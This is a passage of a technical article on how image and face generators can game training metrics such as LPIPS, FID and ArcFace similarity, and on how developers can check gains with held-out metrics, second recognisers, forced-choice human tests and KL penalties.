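The differences are small but probably not due to chance. The drop in PSNR means about 8% more squared error, and the landmark error rose by 5%. When the researchers trained their standard model on three different random sets of 600 photos, the standard deviation was 0.07 for PSNR, 0.023 for landmark error and 0.29 for ArcFace distance. The changes from CLIP to ArcFace were several times larger, at 0.34, 0.145 and 4.03. *LAFR* includes no human study, so it's unclear whether people would notice the difference or which faces they would prefer.

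The comparison also removes the CLIP loss when it adds the ArcFace loss, and the column with no identity loss helps separate the two effects. The ArcFace version is worse than that one on PSNR, NIQE and landmark error but slightly better on DISTS. The ArcFace loss seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat, but part of the gap between the first two columns comes from removing the CLIP loss, which was helping.

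GFPGAN, an older restoration model trained with an ArcFace loss, shows a similar pattern. In the same paper, its average ArcFace similarity to the original photos is 0.722, the highest of the five models compared on this measure, while *LAFR*'s is 0.686. But GFPGAN's landmark error is also higher, at 4.085 against 2.750 for *LAFR*. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the identity loss.

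### Patterns that only a recogniser responds to

In principle, a generator could also fool the recogniser with changes that people don't see. Attackers can use a face recogniser's gradient to compute faint patterns that make the recogniser match a photo to the wrong person, much like the attacks on LPIPS in the previous section. An identity loss passes the same gradient to the generator. A portrait model also receives the reference face as input, so it has the information needed to tailor a pattern to each person.

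None of the experiments in this section tested for such patterns. UMO's scores put a rough limit on their effect, because MultiID-Bench averages three recognisers. If all three gave UNO about 0.428, a pattern that raised one recogniser's score to 1 and left the other two unchanged would raise the average by (1 − 0.428) / 3 = 0.19. The difference between UNO and UMO was 0.304, so at least one other recogniser must also have given UMO a higher score.

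This calculation doesn't rule out a smaller hidden effect or a pattern that fools several recognisers at once, as some attacks on LPIPS fooled other metrics. Hidden patterns in trained portrait models are a plausible risk, but there is no direct evidence of them here. Copying, by contrast, was evident in both the scores and the participants' judgements in the WithAnyone study. A second recogniser that had no role in training, one of the checks in the next section, would help reveal hidden patterns.

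### Where identity losses and near copies are useful

The strongest evidence for identity losses comes from *AnyPhoto*, which added the parts of its method one at a time and tested each version on the MultiID-Bench pictures of three or four people.

| Version | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference face placed at its position in the picture | 0.821 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
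| With the face embedding as an extra input | 0.836 | 0.494 | 0.518 |
| With different and degraded reference photos | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.071 |
| With an ArcFace loss as well | 0.587 | 0.424 | 0.186 |

The first two versions copied heavily from the input face, although neither had an identity loss. They had learned to recreate photos from faces cropped out of those same photos. When the prompt asked for line art, the face stayed photographic and looked pasted onto the drawing.

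To prevent the model from copying the reference face, *AnyPhoto* gradually replaces up to half of the reference faces with other photos of the same person, and blurs or recolours the face it places in the picture. This nearly eliminated copying but also removed most of the likeness, because the diffusion loss alone gave the model too little guidance on what two different photos of a person have in common. Adding the ArcFace loss nearly doubled the similarity to the target, from 0.215 to 0.424, while the copy-paste score rose only to 0.186.

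An identity loss can therefore make a real contribution once the training data no longer makes copying easy. One weakness in the evidence is that Xu and colleagues' user study included only about 30 pictures of three or four people. It used every such picture plus 100 from each of the other two groups, for a total of 230. The small sample probably doesn't matter here because the changes in the table are large, but it would matter when comparing two closely matched models.

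The first two versions of *AnyPhoto*, which produced pasted faces, also scored higher on similarity to the target than the finished method, so a developer who looked only at that score would have kept one of them.

Some users do want a near copy. Someone who needs a tidier profile picture, for example, may want to keep the same expression, hairstyle and glasses. For this purpose, Xu and colleagues give WithAnyone an optional second input from SigLIP, a general image network whose features retain the hairstyle and accessories that ArcFace mostly leaves out. Giving this input more weight increases both similarity to the reference and copying.

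FlashFace offers a similar control over the strength of the reference. Raising it increases both similarity to the target and copying. Zhang and colleagues asked FlashFace for a bronze statue of the actor Dwayne Johnson. At the maximum strength of 1, the face lost its metallic shine and looked like skin, so the best setting was lower. They recommend a strength between 0.75 and 1 and use 0.85 by default.

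## Testing whether a gain is real

When LPIPS falls or face similarity rises during training, a developer still has to find out whether the images improved. The five checks below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Step | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trained score on new images | Coding errors, overfitting | All metric gaming |
| 2. Held-out metrics | Tricks specific to the loss's features | Weaknesses that the metric and the loss share |
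| 3. A second face recogniser | Patterns specific to one recogniser | Copy-paste, bad skin or lighting |
| 4. Forced-choice test | Most faults that people can see | Rare failures, loss of variety |
| 5. Curves over training | The point where the trained score stops tracking quality | Faults that none of the other measures detect |

### Step 1: Use the trained score only to check the training

A better score on the training metric for images outside the training set shows that the training worked, but not that the pictures are better. In the experiment with eleven losses, nearly every network scored best on the metric it was trained on, yet people ranked many of these networks below one trained on plain absolute error.

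*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* found the same pattern in scores for whole sets of images. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of one generator, each on the features of a different network. Each version scored best of the five when measured with the network it was trained on.

A score also loses its independence if the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint, set a loss weight or filter the training images. Metrics closely related to the training loss are only slightly more independent than the loss itself. For example, LPIPS with AlexNet is a weak check on a model trained on LPIPS with VGG, because both networks were trained on ImageNet photographs and the channel weights of both versions were fitted to the same human judgements.

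### Step 2: Add held-out metrics that differ from the loss

For each held-out metric, the developer should check which network computes its features and what data that network was trained on. PSNR and SSIM use no network, which helps explain why they could reveal the gaming of LPIPS described earlier, but they need a reference image. When there isn't one, developers usually use FID.

FID passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones, typically 50,000 of each, through a classifier called Inception-v3, which gives 2,048 features per image. It then compares the two sets:

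$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the generated ones have 2.5 and 0.6, the distance is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

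FID uses features from Inception-v3, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, as were the VGG and AlexNet networks inside LPIPS. A model trained on LPIPS may therefore learn to reproduce whatever ImageNet classifiers respond to, and its FID could improve without any visible change in its images.

This was one reason why Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, stopped using LPIPS. (The other was the cost of running an extra network.) A consistency model generates an image in one step. It learns by making its outputs agree when it starts from the same image at two neighbouring noise levels, so its loss needs a distance between two images. Song and Dhariwal replaced LPIPS with the pseudo-Huber distance, which uses only pixels:

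$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\lVert x - y \rVert^2 + c^2} - c$$

It behaves like squared error when the difference is small compared with $c$ and like ordinary distance when the difference is large, so a few big errors don't dominate training. The table gives the FID of one-step samples.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, with LPIPS | 8.70 | 13.0 |
| New version, with pseudo-Huber | 2.83 | 4.02 |
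| New version, deeper network | 2.51 | 3.25 |

These numbers show that a consistency model can reach a good FID without LPIPS, but not how much LPIPS had inflated the earlier models' scores, because Song and Dhariwal also changed the noise levels, the weighting of the loss and other parts of the training. When they applied some of those changes to every loss, LPIPS still clearly outperformed squared error. Pseudo-Huber overtook LPIPS only when they also increased the number of noise levels.

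### Lowering FID without better pictures

The warning about shared features comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. They lowered the FID of a face generator, StyleGAN2, without changing the generator at all:

1. They generated 250,000 faces.
2. They gave each face a weight, and used gradient descent to adjust the weights until the weighted set had a low FID.
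3. They drew 50,000 faces from the set, using the weights as probabilities.

They then computed the same kind of distance with the features of three other networks.

| Features from | How the network learned | Random faces | Selected faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | ImageNet classes | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | Images without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
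| CLIP | Images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The selected faces looked much like the random ones, even though FID fell by two-thirds, which would normally count as a breakthrough. Visible faults were about as common in faces with high weights as in faces with low weights.

ImageNet has no class for faces or people, so Inception-v3 assigns portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the parts of a portrait that affect FID most usually lie outside the face. A set of portraits with the right share of seat belts and bow ties can therefore get a better FID whatever the faces look like. Matching only the share of images whose most likely class was each ImageNet class lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70.

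The selection also cut KID (Kernel Inception Distance) by 88%. KID compares the two sets with a different formula but uses the same Inception features, so it adds little independent evidence.

Something similar can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at a similar FID and found that it produced many more distorted faces. An earlier human study and the distance based on CLIP features also favoured StyleGAN2.

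This is strong evidence that ImageNet features can leak into FID through a discriminator. The evidence for LPIPS is indirect, because Song and Dhariwal cite this paper for the risk, but its experiments cover selection and discriminators, not perceptual losses. It's still sensible to confirm an FID improvement with features that didn't come from an ImageNet classifier, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend.

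FID depends heavily on how it is computed. One generator's FID was 5.30 with 50,000 images in each set and 11.65 with 5,000. Switching from the TensorFlow version of Inception-v3 to the PyTorch version lowered it to 3.69. Developers should therefore recompute FID for every model with the same code and number of images instead of copying values from papers.

### What recent papers report instead

Many papers now report a second distance alongside FID. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) uses CLIP features to check for leakage from its discriminator. On faces, its one-step generator, D2O-F, has a much lower FID than the earlier method SiD (0.83 against 1.55), but their CLIP-based distances are practically equal (0.81 and 0.80). On ImageNet, D2O-F leads on both, with an FID of 1.13 against 1.52 and a CLIP-based distance of 0.51 against 0.75. The paper concludes that leakage doesn't explain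 its results. That seems right for ImageNet, but on faces the CLIP-based distance doesn't confirm the lead in FID.

DINOv2 features are another common choice. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (2025) reports a kernel distance on them, citing a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues in which this metric agreed best with human judgement. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a Fréchet and a kernel distance on DINOv2 features alongside FID. According to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), Stein and colleagues also found that FID underrates diffusion models on faces.

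PixelGen and PRX Pixel train on a DINOv2 loss, so CLIP features would be a better check for them than DINOv2 features.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* uses six networks to score generated images. For each network, it divides the distance between the generated images and the ImageNet training photographs by the distance between real validation photographs and the same training photographs. It then averages the six ratios, so the validation photographs score 1. FID alone is not enough, because several generators now have a lower FID than the validation photographs' 1.68, although people can still tell their images from real ones.

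The table shows what happened when the researchers fine-tuned a one-step generator on different features. They used CLIP only for evaluation.

| Fine-tuned on | FID | CLIP ratio | Six-network average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

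Training on Inception features cut FID by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID and more than halved the CLIP ratio. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from images with captions, so the CLIP ratio may be somewhat biased toward the SigLIP-trained model. But training on MAE, which learned by reconstructing images without captions, also lowered the CLIP ratio a good deal. In the last row, the six-network average is not a held-out metric because the loss included three of those networks.

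Results in the same paper provide a rough check on whether perceptual losses make FID misleadingly low. The generator in the table is the smallest version of the one-step model from *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows*, which was trained on LPIPS and a ConvNeXt-V2 loss. Before fine-tuning, its six-network average was 4.1 times its FID. JiT-B, a pixel model trained without a perceptual loss, had an average of 15.65 and an FID of 3.71, a ratio of 4.2. If the perceptual losses had made the first model's FID much too low, its ratio should have been clearly higher than JiT-B's. The comparison is crude because the models differ in other ways and the average includes both Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-V2, but it suggests that the effect isn't always large.

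A perceptual loss can make FID worse. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, fine-tuning the pixel model DeCo on LPIPS and DINOv2 losses improved two no-reference metrics, TOPIQ and MANIQA, but worsened FID and a score for how well images match the prompt. A developer who checked only the no-reference metrics would have missed this.

### Where held-out metrics disagree with people

A metric can be independent of the loss and still measure image quality poorly. In *PIPAL*, Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) tested metrics on the outputs of restoration methods, including 19 based on GANs. They collected 1.13 million human choices on 29,000 distorted versions of 250 image patches. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the human scores for two kinds of super-resolution.

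| Metric | Methods trained for pixel accuracy | GAN methods |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| DISTS | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PieAPP | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| PI (no-reference) | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| NIQE (no-reference) | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Every metric did worse on the GAN outputs, and the two no-reference metrics became useless. GANs invent texture that looks plausible but differs from the original, and Gu and colleagues think that the metrics penalise small misalignments too heavily. Replacing the pooling in LPIPS with a more shift-tolerant version raised its correlation on GAN images only from 0.486 to 0.514, so misalignment is probably only part of the problem.

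RankSRGAN (2019) and ESRGAN (2018) show the risk of competing on a single metric. RankSRGAN had better (lower) scores on both PI (2.56 against 3.22) and NIQE (3.82 against 4.78), but people rated ESRGAN slightly higher, and ESRGAN also did slightly better on LPIPS.

PSNR can also fail to reveal gaming. Gu and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an ESRGAN output to improve LPIPS or DISTS while holding PSNR constant, and the results had serious artifacts. An unexpected drop in PSNR is therefore a useful warning sign, but a steady PSNR doesn't show that a gain is real. All these methods date from 2020 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for diffusion models.

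*Beyond FID* (Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, 2026) compared FID with 20 people's judgements of whether faces were real. The generated faces came from 24 checkpoints of one GAN's training run, with FIDs from 4.68 to 20.84 and 30 faces per checkpoint. Participants saw these 720 faces and 720 real photographs for about a third of a second each.

On average, FID ranked the checkpoints sensibly. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of FID meant about 27% lower odds that a person would call a face real. But some faces from checkpoints with a good FID looked fake because of badly drawn glasses or odd skin texture. These faults cover a small area, so they barely change the average features of a large set of images. Well-drawn glasses also made some faces from worse checkpoints look real. The researchers found these patterns by inspecting examples where FID and people disagreed,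 so the study doesn't measure how common they are.

### Step 3: For faces, add a second recogniser

A model trained with an ArcFace loss needs a likeness score from a different face recogniser, because a faint pattern that raises ArcFace similarity depends on the weights of the particular ArcFace network used in training. A recogniser with a different design, training loss and set of training photographs will usually respond less to the same pattern. In the attacks on LPIPS described earlier, altered patches fooled a closely related metric far more often than an unrelated one, so two networks trained with the ArcFace loss on the same photographs are a weak check on each other.

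The raw similarities of two recognisers aren't comparable, so a developer should first run both on real photographs. A simple way to put them on one scale is

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{gen}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

where $s_{\text{gen}}$ is the average similarity between the generated faces and real photographs of the right person, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average for two photographs of one person, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the average for photographs of two different people. The result is 0 for a stranger and 1 for a typical real photograph of the right person. The table uses made-up numbers.

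| Recogniser | Different people | Same person | Before training | After training | Change in $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Second recogniser | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 to 0.64 |

Here most of the gain is specific to ArcFace, so the developer should suspect gaming. If the second recogniser's score had also risen to 0.90, the gain would be unlikely to come from a trick that works only on ArcFace. The developer should report each recogniser's score separately, because the average can rise when only one score does.

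A second recogniser can't detect copy-paste. An exact copy of the reference photo has a similarity of 1 to that photo under any recogniser. Partial copying also raises the similarity under all of them, because every recogniser retains some trace of pose, expression and lighting. To detect copying, the developer has to compare the output with a different photograph of the person and compute the copy-paste score from the previous section.

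It also will not detect waxy skin or a face that looks pasted onto the body, because its embedding leaves out much of the same information as ArcFace's.

### Step 4: Run a forced-choice test

In a forced-choice test, people see two images and pick the better one, instead of rating each image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes several problems with ratings. People understand the categories differently, and someone who has already given a 5 can't score a later, better image any higher. The step from 2 to 3 may also be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Picking one of two images avoids these problems and takes less time.

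A fair test needs a few precautions:

1. Choose the prompts or input images at random, before seeing any outputs.
2. Give both models the same prompt and, where possible, the same starting noise.
3. Hide the models' names and randomise which image appears on the left.
4. Ask about one quality at a time. For restoration, show the original. For likeness, show a photograph of the person that the model didn't receive.
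5. Fix the number of comparisons in advance. Stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false positive much more likely.

*D2PO* (2026), which tunes the sampling steps of diffusion models, used a test of this kind to check its gains on automatic scores. Participants chose the best of three images for each of 30 prompts. The method names were hidden, and all three images were generated from the same starting noise. The new method got 60.3% of the votes, and the two older ones got 27.6% and 12.1%. Each participant cast 90 votes, three on each of 30 sets of images, which give much less information than 90 separate comparisons.

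With only two models, the result is the share of votes each receives. With more, the developer can use the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's choices into one score per model, as Ding and colleagues did for the eleven losses. The method finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The difference between two models' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Only these differences matter, so the developer can set one model's score to zero.

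Suppose people prefer image model A to B in 60% of comparisons and B to C in 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each lead is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, so A leads C by 0.81, which predicts that people will prefer A to C 69% of the time. This lets a developer rank many image models without testing every pair. If people chose A over C only half the time, a single scale wouldn't describe their preferences. They might be judging sharpness in one pair and colour in another.

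*PIPAL*'s Elo scores use the same model on a different scale, where a 200-point lead means a 76% preference. ESRGAN led RankSRGAN by 16 points, so people would choose ESRGAN about 52% of the time. Men and colleagues use a similar model by Thurstone and treat a 75% preference as one "just noticeable difference", which is the result when half the viewers see the difference and the other half guess and are right half the time.

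### How many comparisons a test needs

A small preference takes many comparisons to detect. To distinguish a true preference of $p$ from 50%, the number of independent comparisons is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a winner between two equally good models to 5%. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a true preference of $p$ four times out of five. For $p$ = 0.55, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.42)² = 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives about 780 comparisons.

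| True preference | Bradley–Terry lead | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 30 |

With 780 comparisons, the winner needs at least 53.5% of the votes for the difference to be statistically significant. The threshold rises to about 60% with 100 comparisons, so a test that small would usually miss a true preference of 55%. Finding no significant difference in such a test is therefore weak evidence that there is no preference.

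The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, with a new pair of images and a new person each time. In practice, several people judge the same pair, and each person judges many pairs. If one pair happens to favour model A, most of its votes will go to A, and the extra votes mainly repeat the same information. One person's taste for strong contrast will likewise affect all of that person's votes. In a balanced test, the required number grows by the factor

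$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho_{\text{pair}} + (k - 1)\rho_{\text{person}}$$

where $m$ is the number of votes on each pair of images, $k$ is the number of votes from each person, and the two values of $\rho$ are the correlations between votes that share a pair or a person.

Suppose 20 people each judge 40 of 100 pairs, with each pair getting 8 votes, for 800 votes in all. If the correlation is 0.1 between votes on the same pair and 0.02 between votes by the same person, $D$ = 1 + 0.7 + 0.78 = 2.48. The 800 votes are equivalent to about 320 independent votes, which are too few to detect a 55% preference reliably.

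Adding people can't make up for a small set of images. With 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of votes is equivalent to at most 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 independent ones. At 0.3, the limit is 333. Correlations that high are possible. Nierula and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.30 between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although their images varied more in quality than images from two versions of one model would. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore use as many different images as possible, with one or two votes on each, and spread the votes over many people.

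The analysis also has to account for the repetition. One method is to resample whole image pairs and whole participants at random many times, recompute the result each time, and see how much it varies.

Even a large test can miss rare failures. If 300 random outputs contain no deformed hands, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Side-by-side pairs also don't show whether a model has started to produce much the same picture every time. To check this, the developer can generate several images from one prompt and average the differences between them. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) points out that LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture when used this way, while another metric, DreamSim, also captures layout, pose and content.

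### Step 5: Plot the scores over training and choose a checkpoint

These checks are most informative when the developer repeats them at several points in training. Early on, the trained score, the held-out scores and human preference for the model's images often improve together. If metric gaming begins, the trained score keeps improving while the others level off or get worse. The table shows a made-up run, with 780 independent comparisons per row.

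| Training steps | LPIPS (trained) | CLIP-based distance (held-out) | Preferred to the 20,000-step version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.210 | 6.0 | – |
| 40,000 | 0.190 | 5.2 | 58% |
| 60,000 | 0.178 | 5.1 | 61% |
| 80,000 | 0.169 | 5.6 | 54% |

The last checkpoint has the best LPIPS score, but the one at 60,000 steps does best on both the held-out score and the human choices. Its lead over the last checkpoint, 61% against 54%, is larger than chance would easily produce, but its lead over the checkpoint at 40,000 steps is not.

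Running human tests on every checkpoint would be expensive, so a developer can first use held-out metrics to narrow the choice to two or three. FID is reasonable for this if the loss shares no features with it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider it dependable for following a single training run, and the 24 checkpoints in the face study support that. If the loss shares features with FID, a metric based on another network is safer. In one experiment in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, a poorly chosen training setting still lowered FID from 3.31 to 1.22, while the six-network average rose from 13.70 to 17.67.

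The most useful human evaluation compares images from the checkpoint that scores best on the training metric with images from the one that scores best on held-out metrics. If people prefer the second set, the extra training improved the loss but made the images worse.

Choosing the best of several checkpoints also favours the lucky ones, so the winner's result will be slightly too good. The developer should confirm it with new images and new participants. Testing many pairs raises the chance of at least one false positive, which is 23% for five independent tests at the 5% level. Testing each at 1% brings that chance back to about 5%, but detecting a 55% preference then takes about 1,170 comparisons per pair.

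Sometimes people prefer a model whose held-out score got worse. In *Sculpting NeRF Geometry*, Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson (2026) fine-tuned a generator that produces faces together with their 3D shape. FID worsened from 4.09 to 6.66, yet people preferred the new shapes in 74.4% of comparisons. These results are compatible because FID measured the pictures, while the participants judged the shapes. Whether the new version is better depends on what the developer needs it for. A second forced-choice test, on the pictures, would show whether people notice any decline in their quality.

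## Training changes that reduce gaming

Training changes can reduce gaming by making a metric's weaknesses harder to exploit or by penalising the damage that results. Most also reduce the gain in the trained score, so developers have to judge them by held-out metrics and human choices.

### Averaging LPIPS over random transformations

In E-LPIPS, Kettunen and colleagues make LPIPS harder to exploit by applying a random transformation to both images before comparing them. It shifts them by up to seven pixels, may flip or shrink them, swaps colour channels and darkens each channel by a random amount. The metric is the average LPIPS distance over these transformations $T$:

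$$d_{\text{E}}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),\, T(y))\big]$$

Suppose a faint pattern lowers LPIPS by 0.10 when the image is in its original position but raises it by 0.02 in each of nine shifted positions. Training on plain LPIPS would reward the pattern, but E-LPIPS averages over all ten positions, so the pattern would raise the loss by 0.008.

E-LPIPS also compares the pixels and every convolutional layer of VGG, randomly switches off 1% of the features, and replaces max-pooling with average pooling.

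Kettunen and colleagues attacked the metrics in two ways. In the first, they added slight noise to a photograph and measured the metric's distance between the noisy copy and the original. They then changed the photograph to look as much as possible like a different one without exceeding that distance. In the second, they raised the metric's distance as far as they could while changing the pixels only slightly. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

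| Metric | Pixel change at a good score (noisy copy = 1) | Distance after a small pixel change (two different photographs = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (VGG) | 16.2 | 3.12 |
| LPIPS (SqueezeNet) | 15.2 | 1.74 |
| E-LPIPS | 3.0 | 0.63 |

The attacks on E-LPIPS took its defence into account by using gradients that passed through the random transformations. Similar defences have failed for image classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a similarity metric is easier to protect because an attack has to control features at every layer, whereas fooling a classifier only requires changing its final output.

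They also added the changes to LPIPS one group at a time and repeated the first attack after each addition. No single group provided most of the protection. The pixel change fell from 16.3 to 14.5 with the extra layers and average pooling, then to 10.8 with shifts and flips, 6.3 with colour changes, 4.6 with shrinking, and 3.0 with features randomly switched off.

E-LPIPS is more robust than LPIPS and predicts human judgments about as well. It matched 69.2% of human choices on BAPPS, compared with 68.7% for LPIPS with VGG and 70.1% for LPIPS with SqueezeNet in the same test.

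To test E-LPIPS as a loss, the researchers trained a network with 10 million weights to remove noise from photographs and to enlarge them fourfold. E-LPIPS gave consistently better results than LPIPS, in the scores and by eye, but the differences were small on average. With some network designs, training on LPIPS sometimes got stuck at strange results, but training on E-LPIPS never did. A forced-choice test would show whether viewers notice the improvement.

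When training with E-LPIPS, one random transformation per step is usually enough. Computing the loss and its gradient takes about 20% longer than with LPIPS, but the E-LPIPS paper reports no difference in total training time. Evaluation is slower because the paper recommends averaging at least 300 random transformations per image pair.

### Training the metric on attacks

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) trains the metric itself on altered images. For each BAPPS triplet, an attack slightly changes one of the distorted patches to make the metric's prediction of the human choice as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the metric's channel weights so that it predicts the human choice despite the change.

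The improvement was modest. Averaged over the six BAPPS test sets, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with 69.8% of human choices on ordinary images and 59.9% when an attack could change one patch by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. R-LPIPS agreed with 69.2% and 62.4%, so it recovered about a quarter of the lost agreement. It did better at keeping distances small for nearly invisible changes to larger photographs, even when the attack targeted it directly.

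Ghazanfari and colleagues tested R-LPIPS as a similarity metric and as a tool for building attacks, which doesn't establish its value as a training loss. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) takes a similar approach with CLIP and reports a metric that matches leading ones on ordinary images and resists attacks. The applications it describes are image search and filtering out unsafe content. The evidence for E-LPIPS is more directly about training image models, but it dates from 2019 and covers only two restoration tasks.

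### How a KL penalty works

In reward fine-tuning, a developer starts with a finished model that already makes reasonable pictures. A KL penalty uses that model as an anchor. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training maximises the average reward $R$ minus the divergence, which has a weight of $\beta$:

$$\text{average } R(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}})$$

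If the model could represent any distribution, the best solution would be

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

The new model produces high-reward outputs more often, but an output that was very rare before needs a much higher reward to become common.

Suppose 7% of the original model's videos show an unnaturally stiff face, and such a face adds 0.1 to the reward. With $\beta$ = 1, the share of stiff faces rises only to 7.7%. With $\beta$ = 0.1, it rises to 17%, and with $\beta$ = 0.01 to more than 99.9%. The penalty doesn't distinguish between good and bad changes, so a high $\beta$ also limits real improvements in likeness.

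For a diffusion model, the divergence is easy to compute one sampling step at a time. If the trained and original models add the same amount of random noise $\sigma$ at a step and their average predictions are $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{original}}$, the divergence for that step is $\lVert \mu - \mu_{\text{original}} \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$. In practice, the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the two models' predictions for the same noisy input.

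### A KL penalty and varied target faces in IPRO

The most detailed test of a KL penalty with an ArcFace reward comes from video. Image-to-video models take a photograph as the first frame and generate the rest. The person's face often drifts as they move, especially if it is small in the picture. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, fine-tune these models with a method called IPRO:

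1. Generate a video from pure noise in eight steps, using a fast version of the model.
2. Decode the frames and compute an ArcFace embedding for each face.
3. Compare every generated face with all the faces in the real video that the first frame came from, and use the average similarity as the reward.
4. Back-propagate through the last four sampling steps, as in DRaFT.
5. Add a KL penalty at those four steps.

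Training took only 100 steps, with 64 videos per step. The researchers selected videos with faces no larger than 100 by 100 pixels, where drift is worst.

The pool of real faces in step 3 is meant to prevent copying. If the reward compared each frame only with the first one, the model could do best by freezing the expression in the photograph. With $F$ real faces and $F'$ generated ones, all with embeddings of length one, the reward is

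$$R = \frac{1}{F'} \sum_{i=1}^{F'} g_i \cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} r_j$$

where $g_i$ is the embedding of a generated face, $r_j$ that of a real face, and $m$ the average of the real embeddings. The reward is highest when every generated face points in the direction of $m$. Copying the first frame is therefore no longer the best solution, but a face that never moves could still get the maximum if its embedding matched the average. The pool doesn't reward natural movement, which helps explain why IPRO also needs the KL penalty.

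The table shows the results for Wan 2.2 A14B, an open video model, on a test set of 600 scenes with small faces. The KL ratio is the weight of the KL penalty divided by the weight of the reward.

| Version | Face similarity to the input photograph | Videos judged gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.578 | 7% |
| Face pool, no KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |
| Face pool, KL ratio 1 | 0.722 | 52% |
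| Face pool, KL ratio 10 | 0.694 | 10% |
| Face pool, KL ratio 100 | 0.637 | 9% |
| KL penalty, no face pool | 0.739 | 52% |

The versions of IPRO without the penalty or the pool had the highest similarity but are the worst choices, because faces became stiff and the model responded poorly to prompts that asked for a change, such as opening the eyes. With both, IPRO kept about two-thirds of the gain in similarity and nearly eliminated the increase in gaming.

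The sweep also shows why one trial of a KL penalty isn't enough. A ratio of 1 barely helped. Raising it to 10 cut the gaming rate by 42 percentage points. Raising it further to 100 cut the rate by only one more point and lost half of the remaining gain in similarity. The useful range depends on how the code scales each term, so it will differ for other models and rewards.

Shen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures or video), to decide which videos counted as gamed, asking it whether the face in each was too rigidly consistent with the first frame. They don't report checking its answers against human ones. The large differences in the table are probably real, because an error rate that applied equally to all versions couldn't produce them, but the exact percentages are less certain. The 10% may also be slightly optimistic if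 the researchers used the same test videos to choose the KL ratio.

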